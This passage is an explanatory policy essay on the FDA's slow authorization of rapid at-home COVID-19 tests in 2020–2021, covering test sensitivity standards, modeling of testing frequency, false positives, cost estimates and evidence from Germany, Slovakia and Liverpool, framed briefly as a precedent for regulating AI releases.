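# The FDA's Slow Authorization of Rapid COVID-19 Tests as a Precedent for Approving AI

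## What did the FDA require of at-home COVID tests, and why did critics object?

In 2020 and 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medical products companies may sell, took many months to let Americans buy cheap, rapid COVID-19 tests for home use. Most of these tests were paper strips, much like home pregnancy tests. They missed more infections than laboratory tests did, and the FDA feared that inaccurate tests would mislead users. Critics, above all the Harvard epidemiologist Michael Mina, argued that frequent testing with cheap tests would detect most infected people while they were contagious, and that the delay caused deaths. The economists Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen made the same complaint. The episode also bears on whether AI developers should need official approval before they release a model that is useful but unreliable.

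### How the tests work

A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test copies the viral genetic material on a swab until even a trace is detectable. PCR tests must be processed in a laboratory, and in the summer of 2020 American laboratories were so backlogged that results took a week or more, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Test Paradigm Needed for SARS-CoV-2*. An antigen test detects proteins from the virus. The user swabs their nose, mixes the sample with a liquid and applies it to a paper strip, and in about 15 minutes a line shows whether the protein is present. Because an antigen test doesn't copy what it detects, it turns positive only when the sample contains a lot of virus.

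A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly reports as positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly reports as negative. Both depend on how the condition is defined and how researchers determine who has it. Much of the dispute over home COVID tests is about whether they should look for people who are infected or people who are infectious, meaning able to pass the virus on.

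Review of a new test can normally take months or years. During a declared emergency, the FDA can grant an emergency use authorization, which lets a company sell an unapproved product on less evidence than approval would require. Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's center for medical devices, and Timothy Stenzel, who headed its office for diagnostic tests, recall in an article that the agency began authorizing COVID tests this way on 4 February 2020. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* excerpts their article at length. But companies that wanted to sell home tests had no published standard to meet until the end of July.

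### The July 2020 template

Oakes (2020), in *FDA issues at-home and OTC COVID-19 testing template*, reported the new standard on 29 July. The FDA set it out in a template, a model application containing its recommendations. According to G2 Intelligence's *FDA Offers New Guidance on Validating SARS-CoV-2 Tests in "Non-Laboratory" Settings*, an over-the-counter (non-prescription) test should be positive for 90% of people who test positive on an authorized molecular test, in practice PCR, and negative for 99% of those who test negative. These measures, called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", are sensitivity and specificity calculated by treating the PCR result as correct. For a prescription test, the recommended positive percent agreement was 80%.

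The developer of an over-the-counter test also had to watch at least 100 ordinary people use it, for instance 50 testing themselves and 50 testing somebody else. For a prescription test, 30 people were enough. Both kinds of test needed a separate clinical trial of at least 150 people, which had to continue until it found 30 positives, ideally including at least ten in people without symptoms.

With only 30 positives in a trial, a test could miss at most three and still meet the 90% threshold. A test that truly detected 85% of PCR-positive people would pass such a trial about one time in three.

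The FDA considered its requirements lenient. In its announcement, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, the agency acknowledged that it was accepting lower sensitivity than it expected of laboratory tests, and said the "tremendous benefits" of wider access generally outweighed the risk. The figures were not binding, and on a call with developers on 2 September, Stenzel described them as starting points for discussion (transcribed in FDA, 2020). He was open to serial testing, in which the same person tests repeatedly at short intervals. A company could sell two strips together, for day one and day three, and the FDA would judge the combined result.

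### Why PCR makes a disputed yardstick

PCR can stay positive for days after a person has stopped being contagious, because fragments of the virus's genetic material linger. Suppose, hypothetically, that PCR finds 100 people positive, of whom 60 are infectious. A strip that detects 58 of those 60 and 14 of the other 40 has a sensitivity of about 97% for infectiousness, but only 72% when measured against PCR, which is too low for the FDA. Even a strip that detected all 60 would also have to detect 30 of the other 40 to reach the FDA's threshold, and many of those 30 would gain nothing from isolating.

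Missing some of the 40 would matter, because a person whose infection PCR catches early, before the virus has multiplied, may test negative on a strip today and be contagious tomorrow. How much harm this does depends on how soon the person tests again.

David Paltiel, a professor at the Yale School of Public Health, described the problem to the investigative news outlet ProPublica as a confusion between tests of infection and tests of infectiousness, which served different purposes but had to go through the same regulatory process. The FDA would not consider results broken down by how much virus people carried, because it regarded the usual way of measuring that as inconsistent. That was a fair technical complaint, but it kept in place the standard that suited strips least. Stenzel, the agency's top test official, understood the distinction. He told developers on the September call that he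 mainly wanted good detection in the first five to seven days of symptoms, when the risk of infecting others is highest. Yet the over-the-counter threshold still applied to detection among everyone who tested positive by PCR.

### One early test and its application

ProPublica reported how this affected E25Bio, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Irene Bosch, a co-founder, had developed quick tests for tropical diseases and adapted the method to the coronavirus within weeks. She thought a factory could soon make 100,000 tests a week at under $10 each. On 21 March 2020, when the United States had recorded only a few hundred COVID deaths, she applied for emergency authorization based on laboratory results. An FDA reviewer told her she would need a clinical trial.

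By April Bosch had arranged a trial at three Florida hospitals. The strip detected 80% of the PCR-positive swabs and correctly cleared 94% of the negatives. Among people with higher viral loads, it detected every case. In July the FDA issued a template that called for 90% sensitivity. A second trial, with 257 users of a shared laboratory building who tested twice a week, found a sensitivity of 79%, though the strip detected nearly all the infections in the first few days after symptoms began. In late October the FDA gave Bosch 48 hours to answer a request for more data. She replied late, and the agency had already closed the application. Soon afterwards the company's leadership asked her to resign.

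Three outside experts who read her submissions for ProPublica thought the test came close to what the FDA later accepted. Mina, who had followed the company's progress, said that with no other options available "it would have been a very good test".

Accounts of this episode usually give too little attention to specificity. If ten of 1,000 people are infected, the strip, at 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity, finds eight of them but also gives about 59 false positives, so roughly seven of every eight positives are wrong. At the FDA's 99% specificity, there would be about ten false positives. The strip's defenders noted that people could confirm a positive with PCR, but PCR testing had a week's backlog. The FDA's request to Bosch for fewer false positives was reasonable, whatever one thinks of the 90% sensitivity standard.

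### Mina's campaign for a $1 test

Mina began to argue publicly for paper strips in the summer of 2020. In a *New York Times* op-ed of 3 July, reprinted by Gulf News, he and the economist Laurence Kotlikoff urged the FDA to encourage simple home tests and approve them faster. BioWorld reported that on a call with reporters on 7 August he blamed the agency's "archaic view" of testing. He wanted everybody to test every day or two with strips that cost about a dollar. In Harvard Gazette's *Cheap, frequent COVID tests could be 'akin to vaccine,' professor says* (2020), he estimated that the existing system caught fewer than 3% of cases early enough to affect whether the person infected anybody else. He said that outbreaks would disappear "in a matter of weeks" if people who tested positive stayed home, a claim that rests on models of frequent testing and on people actually staying home after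 a positive result.

When people asked Mina why nobody was doing this already, he told them, "It is illegal to do this right now." A company that sells a strip to tell buyers whether they have the virus is selling a diagnostic device, which the FDA has had the power to regulate since 1976. Mina instead wanted to use the strips to lower the amount of virus in a whole population, and Harvard Magazine reported that no approval process existed for that purpose. He suggested that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might certify such tests. In an article for *Time*, which the Harvard Chan School summarized, he asked for a new authorization pathway at either the FDA or the CDC.

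The FDA could plausibly have created the missing pathway from what it already had. Its thresholds were recommendations, Stenzel had offered to consider tests in pairs, and Joshua Sharfstein, once the FDA's second-in-command, told ProPublica that the government could have listed the different uses of a test and set a performance level for each. But nobody did this in 2020, and an official's stated openness was hardly enough reason for a developer to build a factory. Mina also worried that companies would try to match PCR's accuracy by making the strips more expensive, which would defeat the purpose of a cheap test.

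He wanted government funding as well as regulatory change. The firms with suitable strips were mostly small, and he expected them to make millions of tests a week when the country needed hundreds of millions. Harvard Magazine's *Rapid Tests Key to Control of COVID-19* (2020) reported that by December he was lobbying Congress to include money for rapid tests in its stimulus bill.

In November 2021, Mina left Harvard to become chief science officer of eMed, which sells remotely supervised home testing, including with Abbott's BinaxNOW strip. He had already been making the same argument for well over a year.

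### The FDA's reasons

The FDA chose these numbers because it worried about what people would do with a result when no doctor was present. An infected person who tests negative may feel reassured and visit her parents. People may also swab badly or misread the line. A later edition of the FDA's *Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests* refers to "significant risks associated with misinterpretation and misuse of test results" and has companies print a warning about false negatives on the box. On a 5 August call, according to another FDA transcript (2020), Stenzel explained that he wanted to see more unskilled users get accurate results because the emergency rules already required so little evidence.

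The agency's record on this point is mixed. In 1972 it recalled an early home pregnancy test as unreliable while laboratories kept using the same test, and in the late 1980s it effectively banned home tests for HIV. *Improving the FDA* (Rinehart 2023), a policy paper critical of the agency, recounts both episodes and cites later research in which women at home made about as many errors as laboratories did. However, outside experts shared the FDA's doubts in 2020. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that people would be making important decisions based on results that were hard to interpret.

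The officials also had their own recent failure with antibody tests to consider. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell these tests, which detect a past infection through the body's immune response, without authorization. A company only had to validate its own test, notify the agency and state on its reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test. Only certified laboratories were supposed to use the tests. Politicians then began to promote them as a way to reopen the economy, and 164 manufacturers had notified the FDA by the end of April, according to MedTech Dive. Some of the tests performed poorly, and some companies made false claims or falsified data. The FDA reversed the policy that spring. By February 2021 it had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert.

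In their 2021 article, Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let antibody tests onto the market without review. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) also treats the episode as a case of insufficient regulation. The official who oversaw that flood of bad tests was understandably reluctant to risk another a few months later.

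The antibody affair is weaker evidence against Mina than it seems, though, because the FDA had dropped review altogether, whereas Bosch had submitted her data for review and critics such as Paltiel wanted reviewers to apply a different standard. The agency also did not require advance permission for every test, though it did for home tests. On that August call, Stenzel said that the vast majority of the hundreds of applications then at the agency came from developers who could already sell their tests while they waited, on what he called the "honor system".

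The FDA's other defense was that it had no good applications to approve. It told ProPublica that many submissions for home tests contained incomplete or poor data, and that it would quickly have authorized a sound one in early or mid-2020. In mid-September 2020, Stenzel said his office had received no applications for home use since publishing the template. The strips may have been bad, or the 90% threshold may have deterred companies from applying. Bosch's case fits the second explanation, but one company is not enough to establish it.

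### From the first authorizations to the backlog

On 17 November 2020 the FDA authorized the first test that people could carry out entirely at home, a kit from Lucira Health. It gave a result in 30 minutes but required a prescription, as Perrone (2020) reported for the Associated Press. It was also a molecular test, which amplifies genetic material much as PCR does, not the cheap strip Mina had in mind. On 15 December the FDA authorized the first over-the-counter antigen test, made by the Australian company Ellume, which the NIH (2020), the federal medical research agency, had helped to fund. The test had a Bluetooth connection and cost $39 a year later. The FDA authorized a version of BinaxNOW the same week, with an eMed guide watching the user by video.

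The FDA loosened its approach in March 2021. It published a template for tests sold in packs of two or more for serial use, and on 31 March it authorized BinaxNOW and Quidel's QuickVue for over-the-counter sale. Both were strip tests roughly like the one E25Bio had proposed a year earlier, but they came from much larger companies. By Rinehart's count, the agency had authorized two rapid home tests by the end of February, and it added four in March and two in June. By then Germany had many more tests, and they were cheaper.

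Demand soon exceeded supply. On 4 October 2021 the FDA authorized Flowflex, from ACON Laboratories, and on 25 October the government announced a streamlined process for home tests, in which the NIH would help evaluate promising candidates. ASBMB's *Why you can't find cheap at-home COVID tests*, a reprinted Kaiser Health News article, reports that a startup called Blink Science had heard that more than 3,000 applications were waiting and that the FDA lacked the staff to review them, but that number is hearsay. The FDA said it had received more than 4,500 requests during the whole pandemic, for COVID tests of every kind, and that most of those still coming in were not for over-the-counter tests. A consultancy's review put the median time to an authorization at seven days as of March 2021, and to a denial at 38. Some applications could still have taken much longer than the median, and one reviewer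 who quit told ProPublica that files sat for a long time with the managers above him.

The FDA's caution had some support in the same months. Ellume recalled 2.2 million tests because too many gave false positives, and the FDA warned that using them could lead to serious harm or death. Mara Aspinall, an investor in health companies, said a repeat of the problems with antibody tests would have destroyed the credibility of antigen tests. She sat on the board of OraSure, which already had an authorized test to sell.

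In November 2021 the FDA lowered the sensitivity it expected of a single over-the-counter test from 90% to 80%. ProPublica pointed out that Bosch's strip had missed the 80% mark by one percentage point a year and a half earlier. The strip fell further short on specificity. It reached 94% in her Florida trial, and the FDA still asks for 98% in the later template.

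## Why could a less sensitive test stop more infections?

The critics' argument depends on how the amount of virus in a person's nose and throat changes during an infection. Some of the best early data came from the National Basketball Association, which tested players, staff and vendors almost every day when it resumed its season in the summer of 2020. This picked up infections that ordinary testing would have found late or never. *Viral dynamics of acute SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Kissler, Fauver and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 46 new infections from this program. On average, the amount of virus took 3.3 days to rise from barely detectable to its peak and 8.5 days to decline. It grew about thirtyfold a day before the peak but fell only about fourfold a day afterwards.

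*Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (Larremore, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) puts PCR's detection limit at about 1,000 copies of viral genetic material per milliliter of sample, and an antigen test's at about 100,000. Samples with under a million copies contain little or no live virus. At the basketball rates, the virus takes about 1.3 days to grow from 1,000 copies to 100,000, and more than three days to fall back again. So an antigen test turns positive about a day later than PCR and negative several days earlier, and by then the person is mostly no longer infectious. Some people stay positive on PCR for much longer. In *Duration of viral infectiousness and correlation with symptoms and diagnostic testing*, researchers tested 51 people three to four weeks after their symptoms began. Half were still positive by PCR, though live virus was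 rare after two weeks.

Mina sometimes overstated this. In American Scientist's *Bringing Clarity to COVID-19 Testing* (2021), he said the virus grows from just detectable on PCR to a billion copies within 24 hours. At the rate Kissler and colleagues measured, that would take about four days. He also said people are infectious for only about 20% of the time they test positive by PCR. The Ragon Institute (2025), which studied later variants, found live virus for about 4 to 6 days and positive PCR results for 12 to 14, or roughly 30% to 50% of the time. The pattern he described is still right. PCR gives about a day's extra warning at the start of an infection, then many days of positive results that don't help prevent spread.

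### Judging the whole testing regimen

*Rethinking Covid-19 Test Sensitivity* (Mina, Parker and Larremore, 2020) argued that the FDA should evaluate whole testing regimens instead of single tests, just as doctors judge drugs by the course of treatment instead of the single dose. The FDA would measure how likely a regimen was to find infected people in time to stop them infecting others. The country's very accurate tests were doing badly by this measure. The CDC estimated in June 2020 that there had been ten times as many infections as the tests had found, so the testing system as a whole had a sensitivity of 10% at best.

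Larremore and colleagues, including Mina, had built a model to estimate what a better testing regimen would achieve. Each simulated person's viral load crossed 1,000 copies about three days after exposure, peaked within another three days and then declined more slowly. People were infectious only above a million copies, tested positive whenever their load exceeded the test's detection limit, and isolated as soon as the result came back. The researchers also assumed that 35% of people would isolate because of symptoms if they had not already tested positive.

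In the study's simulations, weekly testing removed 62% to 66% of all infectiousness and testing every two weeks removed 45% to 47%, with little difference between the two kinds of test. The wait for results mattered far more than the kind of test. In one example, a person tests positive two days after the infection peaks. Isolating immediately removes 65% of that person's infectiousness, but waiting two days for the result reduces this to 31%. The study also simulated an epidemic already under way, with 4% of the population infected and each infected person infecting 1.5 others. When 75% of people took a rapid test every three days, total infections fell by 88%.

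The conclusion that sensitivity hardly matters follows directly from the assumptions. If strips detect 100,000 copies and people become infectious at a million, a strip can't miss an infectious person, and PCR's only advantage is that it can detect the virus during the short period of growth before a strip can. Larremore and colleagues also tried a less sensitive strip that needed a million copies, and got similar results. In the simulated epidemic, they also let 10% of positive samples fail because of bad swabbing. But they assumed that everyone who tested positive would isolate, and that each person's refusal to take part was independent of everyone else's. In reality, refusal clusters in certain places and social groups.

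### A worked example

Suppose a person is infectious for five days, PCR can also detect the infection on the two days before, and people isolate from the day they receive a positive result. With weekly PCR, exactly one test falls within the seven detectable days, and it is equally likely to fall on any of them. If results take two days, a person swabbed on the first detectable day isolates for all five infectious days, a person swabbed on the second isolates for four, and people swabbed on the remaining days isolate for three, two, one, zero and zero. The average is 2.1 of the five days, or 43%. With instant results, the corresponding numbers are 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 3.6 days, or 71%.

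Now take an instant antigen test that detects 80% of infectious people and nobody before they are infectious.

| Testing schedule | Infectious days prevented |
|---|---|
| PCR weekly, seven-day wait | 0% |
| PCR weekly, two-day wait | 43% |
| PCR weekly, instant result | 71% |
| PCR every three days, two-day wait | 80% |
| Antigen test weekly | 34% |
| Antigen test every three days | 67% |

PCR stops more infections than antigen strips when people can use it equally often and get results quickly. Even with a two-day wait, PCR every three days stops more than strips every three days. The strips do better only when PCR is slow or infrequent, as it was for Americans in the summer of 2020, so the case for them was mostly about price and speed.

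Berrig, Andreasen and Nielsen (2022), in *Heterogeneity in testing for infectious diseases*, derived a general formula for this kind of calculation. For a disease with a five-day infectious period, they found that a test with only 50% sensitivity, used every two days, does as well as a perfect test used every five days. But if results take one day, no amount of testing can prevent more than 80% of transmission. The benefit of frequent testing also shrinks when some people test constantly and others hardly ever, because the extra tests go to people who would soon have learned they were infected anyway.

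### When repeating the test doesn't help

In these calculations, every miss is due to chance. According to the research digest Brief19 (2020), a test that misses 20% of infections purely by chance will miss the same person three times in a row less than 1% of the time. Under that assumption, daily antigen testing in the worked example would prevent 95% of infectious days.

But the same fifth of people might test negative every time, perhaps because they swab badly or because most of their virus is in the throat. Daily testing would then prevent only 80% of infections, and testing five times a day would do no better. For people who test every three days, the share prevented would fall only from 67% to 64%, because they take just one or two tests while infectious and so rely less on repetition.

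Repeat testing catches some missed infections more reliably than others. If a strip is negative because the infection has only just begun, tomorrow's strip will probably be positive, so repetition works even better than it would if misses were random. But a person who barely touches the swab to her nostril will probably do the same tomorrow, so repetition helps less. Larremore and colleagues optimistically assumed that bad swabbing on one test didn't make it more likely on the next.

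### A simulated campus

*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) applied the same reasoning to a college with 5,000 students. Ten students had undetected infections at the start of an 80-day semester, and ten more caught the virus off campus every week. In the base case, each infected student infected 2.5 others. Every test took eight hours to give a result, so the more sensitive tests were no slower.

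When the college isolated only students with symptoms, 4,970 caught the virus. Weekly use of a 90%-sensitive test reduced that to 1,118, and use of a 70%-sensitive test every three days reduced it to 379. The more frequent testing also cost less, $1.6 million against $2.8 million, because Paltiel and colleagues assumed that the less sensitive test cost $10 and the more sensitive one $50. Using the more sensitive test every three days would have reduced infections to 280, but preventing those 99 additional infections would have cost about $52,000 each.

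The result depends on how fast the virus spreads. In the worst case, with 3.5 new infections per infected student and 25 a week from outside, 2,373 students were infected even with the cheap test every three days, and the college would have needed daily testing. The weekly 90% sensitive test was almost useless, with 4,951 infections.

In *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency*, Forde and Ciupe (2021) modeled what happens when strips are no more plentiful than PCR tests, with enough of either to test 10% of the population each day. After half a year, 55% of people had caught the virus under PCR testing with a five-day wait for results, and 47% under antigen testing with a half-day wait. With an even less sensitive strip, the share was 58%, worse than with the delayed PCR results. People in the model stayed infectious for eight days, and the antigen test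 could detect them for less than five of those. When Forde and Ciupe used the strips' lower price to test more often, the share infected fell to as little as 1.2%. Mina's plan therefore needed a very large supply of strips as well as permission to sell them.

### The problem of false positives

Frequent testing of healthy people produces a lot of false alarms. On the first day of Paltiel's simulated semester, ten of the 5,000 students have the virus, or 0.2%. A test with 70% sensitivity finds seven of them. With 98% specificity, it also flags about 100 of the 4,990 uninfected students, so 93% of the positive results are wrong. If the college tests daily, an average of 116 students are in isolation at any time, and 95 of them are healthy. Paltiel and colleagues concluded that specificity would matter far more than sensitivity.

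*SARS-CoV-2 Testing*, an American Society for Microbiology position statement by four laboratory specialists, estimated what would happen if every American took Abbott's BinaxNOW test on the same day. At the 98.5% specificity that Abbott reported, 5.5 million people would test positive, and 4.9 million of those results would be false. American laboratories could run only about a million confirmatory PCR tests a day. The specialists feared that people would soon stop trusting the tests and stop isolating.

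In *Rethinking Covid-19 Test Sensitivity*, the article ASM was responding to, Mina, Parker and Larremore had already proposed confirming positive results with PCR or with a second rapid test that detects a different viral protein. If false positives are independent, a second test with 98% specificity cuts the 100 false alarms on campus to two. Mina had some evidence for independence. He told American Scientist that when his team reran a false positive on the same kind of test, the error did not recur. In Paltiel's model a confirmatory test let healthy students out of isolation after 24 hours, and a second strip would take minutes. ASM was right that data on this approach were lacking in 2020. Still, finding an infection early is worth the trouble of a second strip, and I would not reject the plan over false positives.

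Measured specificity may also be higher than 98%. Mina said that BinaxNOW gave about one false positive in 1,500 tests if users counted only a line that crossed the whole strip. At that rate, the campus would have about three false alarms on the first day. Other brands did less well. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, a British trial in patients with symptoms, reported specificities of 98.5% and 98.8%, which would mean 60 to 75 false alarms.

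ASM also doubted that the country could pay for the plan or that people would cooperate. At $5 a strip, testing everybody three times a week would cost $4.9 billion a week. Mina estimated that testing twice a week for five months would cost up to $20 billion, which is plausible only if strips cost about a dollar each. Cooperation is harder to estimate, but if only half of the people who test positive stay home, antigen testing every three days prevents 34% of infectious days in the worked example instead of 67%.

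### Infection, infectiousness and the missing yardstick

The economist Joshua Gans went further than Mina, arguing in *Test Sensitivity for Infection versus Infectiousness of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) that a less sensitive test can be better for deciding whom to isolate even if it is no cheaper and people use it no more often. In his model, an isolated person loses an amount *u*, and society loses a larger amount *C* when an infectious person stays free. Suppose a test already detects viral loads too low to infect anybody. Making it more sensitive only isolates more people who are not infectious, each of whom loses *u*. If a test already misses some infectious people, making it less sensitive adds a net loss of *C* − *u* for each additional one it misses. The test is therefore most valuable when its detection limit is exactly the viral load at which people become infectious. A doctor deciding on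 treatment wants the lowest possible limit, so a regulator who judges every test by that standard will favor the wrong tests for isolation.

Gans added, however, that isolating people just before they become infectious is also worthwhile, so without frequent testing the best limit may be somewhat lower. If *C* is ten times *u*, missing an infectious person does nine times as much harm as isolating a harmless one, so an authority that doesn't know exactly where infectiousness begins should prefer a test that is slightly too sensitive.

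In practice, nobody knows exactly who is infectious. The standard way to look for live virus is to try to grow it from a sample in cells. This requires a high-containment laboratory, and according to *Quantitative SARS-CoV-2 subgenomic RNA as a surrogate marker for viral infectivity*, a reliable negative result takes at least seven days. Even then, failure to grow the virus doesn't prove that the person couldn't have infected anybody. A company could hardly have run a quick trial against such a standard.

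The obvious substitute is a cutoff in viral load. In *Contagiousness sensitivity* (2020), Chris Said, who ran a campaign website for rapid tests, proposed 100,000 copies per milliliter. He conceded that the true cutoff might be ten times higher or lower and that the same load might be more contagious early in an infection than late. He still thought a rough measure of contagiousness was better than a precise measure of something else. Later work supports both his concession and his general point. *The ratio between SARS-CoV-2 RNA viral load and culturable viral titre differs*, a case study of one man, found that the amount of live virus for a given viral load changed over the course of the infection.

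A rapid test's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which samples it is expected to detect. *The Comparative Clinical Performance of Four SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Tests* compared four tests on the same 100 samples. The tests detected between 24% and 50% of the PCR-positive samples, but between 82% and 100% of those with more than a million copies of viral RNA. Rapid tests miss some infectious people as well as people who carry only noninfectious remnants of the virus. *Relationship of SARS-CoV-2 Antigen and Reverse Transcription PCR Positivity for Viral Cultures* reports live virus in a small share of samples that were positive by PCR but negative on a rapid test.

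Any particular cutoff can therefore be disputed. But the FDA also chose a cutoff, in effect, when it scored strips against every positive PCR result. That cutoff was roughly 1,000 copies, a thousand times lower than the level at which Larremore and colleagues considered people infectious.

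## What did the delay cost, and did rapid tests work where they were used?

*Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests* (Atkeson, Droste and colleagues, 2020), which three economists wrote with Mina, estimates that the United States would have prevented 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to its GDP if everybody had taken a rapid test about once a week from June 2020 to the end of the year. Critics of the FDA often apply these figures to a different scenario, in which people could have bought rapid home tests during that period, and Rinehart attributes the whole loss to the agency's delays.

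### The assumptions behind the 117,000 deaths

Atkeson and colleagues combined a model of the epidemic in five age groups with a model of an economy with 66 sectors. When deaths rise, people in the model work and spend less, but after long periods of high unemployment they tire of staying at home. The researchers compared the testing program with a country that keeps testing at its summer 2020 rate. *Saving lives and spurring growth* (Clement 2021) summarizes three versions of the program, each lasting seven months.

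| What follows a positive result | Share who isolate | Added testing cost | Added GDP | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR test for half of positives | 25% before PCR, 75% after | $50 billion | $244 billion | 65,000 |
| PCR test for all positives | 25% before PCR, 75% after | $55 billion | $541 billion | 152,000 |
| Second rapid test, no PCR | 50% | $28 billion | $395 billion | 117,000 |

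The critics' figure is in the last row. All three versions assume weekly testing, so the range from 65,000 to 152,000 comes from how the program confirms positives and how many people then isolate. There was no national program in which to measure those isolation rates.

The model also doesn't include the FDA. Testing 330 million people every week takes about 330 million strips a week. Irene Bosch of E25Bio had hoped to make 100,000 a week, so authorizing her test immediately would have supplied about 0.03% of the program. Bigger companies could have made far more, and would probably have built factories sooner if they had expected a quick decision. If faster authorization had produced ten million extra strips a week from June, and the benefits shrank in proportion, it would have saved about 3,500 lives rather than 117,000. This calculation is crude, since strips sent to nursing homes and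 outbreaks would save more lives apiece than strips spread evenly, but it shows how much the 117,000 figure depends on manufacturing and public money.

The estimate of lives saved also shrinks with time. In *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests with a Vaccine Rollout* (2021), the same four researchers put it at 20,000 or more, but still expected the program to pay for itself.

### Germany had more tests, and cheaper ones

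Rinehart's comparison with Germany is better evidence about the regulator. At the end of April 2021, Germany had officially approved 27 rapid tests and the United States six. By January 2022, Germany had approved 38 and the United States 16. That month, a test cost about $3.90 on Amazon in Germany and $16.66 in the United States. Roche applied to the FDA in February 2021, the same month Germany let it sell its test for home use. By mid-summer, the FDA was telling Roche that its European home-test trials wouldn't count.

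Germany's rules were flawed at first. In late 2020 it accepted the looser European standards, and distributors could import Chinese tests by forwarding the manufacturer's paperwork to the authorities. After reports that some tests performed badly, the government raised its requirements in March 2021 and then quickly approved tests that met them. Tests already on the market could stay until their existing permissions expired.

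Germany also created demand for tests. The government reimbursed approved tests, and people needed a negative result from one to enter shops and restaurants, so manufacturers could count on customers in a way that no American manufacturer could. It is hard to say how much of the price gap the FDA caused, both because of this difference in demand and because the January 2022 prices come from the peak of the Omicron wave, when American shelves were empty. The gap in the number of authorized brands is easier to blame on the agency. These comparisons don't measure how many infections Germany's extra tests prevented.

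### Other reasons tests were scarce

Rinehart concedes that regulation was not the only cause of the shortages in late 2021, because Omicron made demand jump everywhere. Public purchasing also mattered. Britain gave residents plenty of free rapid tests until April 2022. The US government bought 150 million BinaxNOW tests for professional use in August 2020, but they would have lasted less than half a week in the program that Atkeson and colleagues modeled.

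Demand then collapsed. After vaccination spread in the spring of 2021, Abbott sold so few tests that it cut production and laid off workers, the *New York Times* reported that August. Abbott already had its authorization, so the FDA did not cause these cuts. A few months later the country was short of tests again. A government order large enough to keep the factories running would have helped, whatever the FDA did.

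The FDA still made the shortage worse. With 16 brands instead of 38, fewer companies could expand when Omicron came. Cheaper strips might also have sold better during the summer slump. But without more public orders, faster authorization would still have left Americans well short of Mina's plan.

### Slovakia tested nearly everyone

Slovakia made the best-known attempt at mass testing in 2020. After a pilot in four counties, the government offered antigen tests to most of the population on the weekend of 31 October, and did so again a week later in 45 counties with more infections. Medical staff took the swabs. *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the campaign used about 5.3 million tests and found 50,466 positives. In the 45 counties, the share of people testing positive fell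 by 58% in one week.

False positives were not a serious problem. In some counties, so few people tested positive that the test's specificity must have been above 99.85%, far better than the figure of about 98% that worried American specialists.

Other measures also contributed to the 58% fall. Slovakia had closed restaurants and restricted gatherings over the same weeks. People who tested positive had to quarantine with their households, and anybody who declined the test also had to quarantine. Kahanec, Lafférs and Schmidpeter (2021), in *The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19 on the prevalence*, report that inspectors could fine people without a negative certificate up to €1,659, about one and a half times the average monthly wage. This programme was very different from people testing themselves at home. Pavelka and colleagues could reproduce the fall in a simulation only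 by assuming that both the restrictions and the testing had a substantial effect. Their simulated prevalence fell by 70% between the first two rounds with household quarantine and by 22% without it.

Some of the decline between rounds would have appeared even if the campaign had prevented no infections, because people who tested positive in the first round were in quarantine during the second and couldn't test positive again.

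Kahanec and colleagues avoided this problem by using the country's ordinary testing data. The government retested only districts where at least 0.7% of first-round tests were positive, a threshold it chose after that round. The researchers compared districts above and below the threshold, which had the same national restrictions. Two weeks after the second round, the retested districts had up to 30% fewer new infections than they otherwise would have had. After three weeks the difference was gone. This estimate is more believable, although it covers only the second round and includes the effect of the quarantine rules that came with it. The fading effect also fits the theory well, since a single round of testing isolates people who are infectious that week but not those who become infectious later.

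### Liverpool and its hospitals

Liverpool's program was voluntary. From 6 November 2020, anybody without symptoms who lived or worked in the city could go to a test site, swab themselves under supervision, and be tested with a rapid test made by Innova. By 2 January 2021, a third of the population had taken at least one test, and about a third of those had taken more than one.

*Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions* (Zhang, Barr and colleagues, 2022) compared Liverpool with a weighted mix of neighborhoods elsewhere in England, matched on deprivation, age, chronic illness, previous COVID admissions and other factors. In the first month, Liverpool had 43% fewer COVID admissions than the comparison group, a difference of 146. Over the full two months, it had 25% fewer, a difference of 239.

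Both Liverpool and the comparison areas were in national lockdown for most of the first month, so lockdown doesn't explain the 43% reduction. The 25% reduction is less certain because it depends on a correction for December, when Liverpool had looser restrictions than most similar places. Zhang and colleagues made this correction using their own estimate of the stricter rules' effect. Without the correction, the reduction was 16%, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

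Even the first month's result looks too large for the rapid tests alone to explain. Only 24% of the population took one. Zhang and colleagues calculated that 239 fewer admissions implies about 6,800 fewer infections, and they compared this with the 5,110 people who tested positive. But they also report that the rapid tests themselves found only 2,113 people. Finding each of those people would have had to prevent more than three infections on average, which is a lot in a winter of heavy restrictions unless each would have started a long chain of infections. The city had also run a large publicity campaign, which may have made everybody more careful, and the researchers say their method can't separate its effect from that of the tests. Liverpool is good evidence that a testing campaign can keep people out of hospital, but it's unclear how much the rapid tests contributed.

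Uptake was lower in poorer neighborhoods, where infection tended to be higher. This mismatch weakens a voluntary program, as the models of uneven testing predict.

### The English school trial

The study with the strongest design was a trial that addressed a narrower question. In spring 2021, English pupils who had been near an infected person at school had to quarantine at home. *Study‐design in pandemics* recounts that researchers randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges to keep this rule or to offer daily tests instead. In the testing schools, contacts swabbed their own noses each morning under supervision, and those who tested negative went to class. They still had to isolate at home after school and on weekends, according to *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*.

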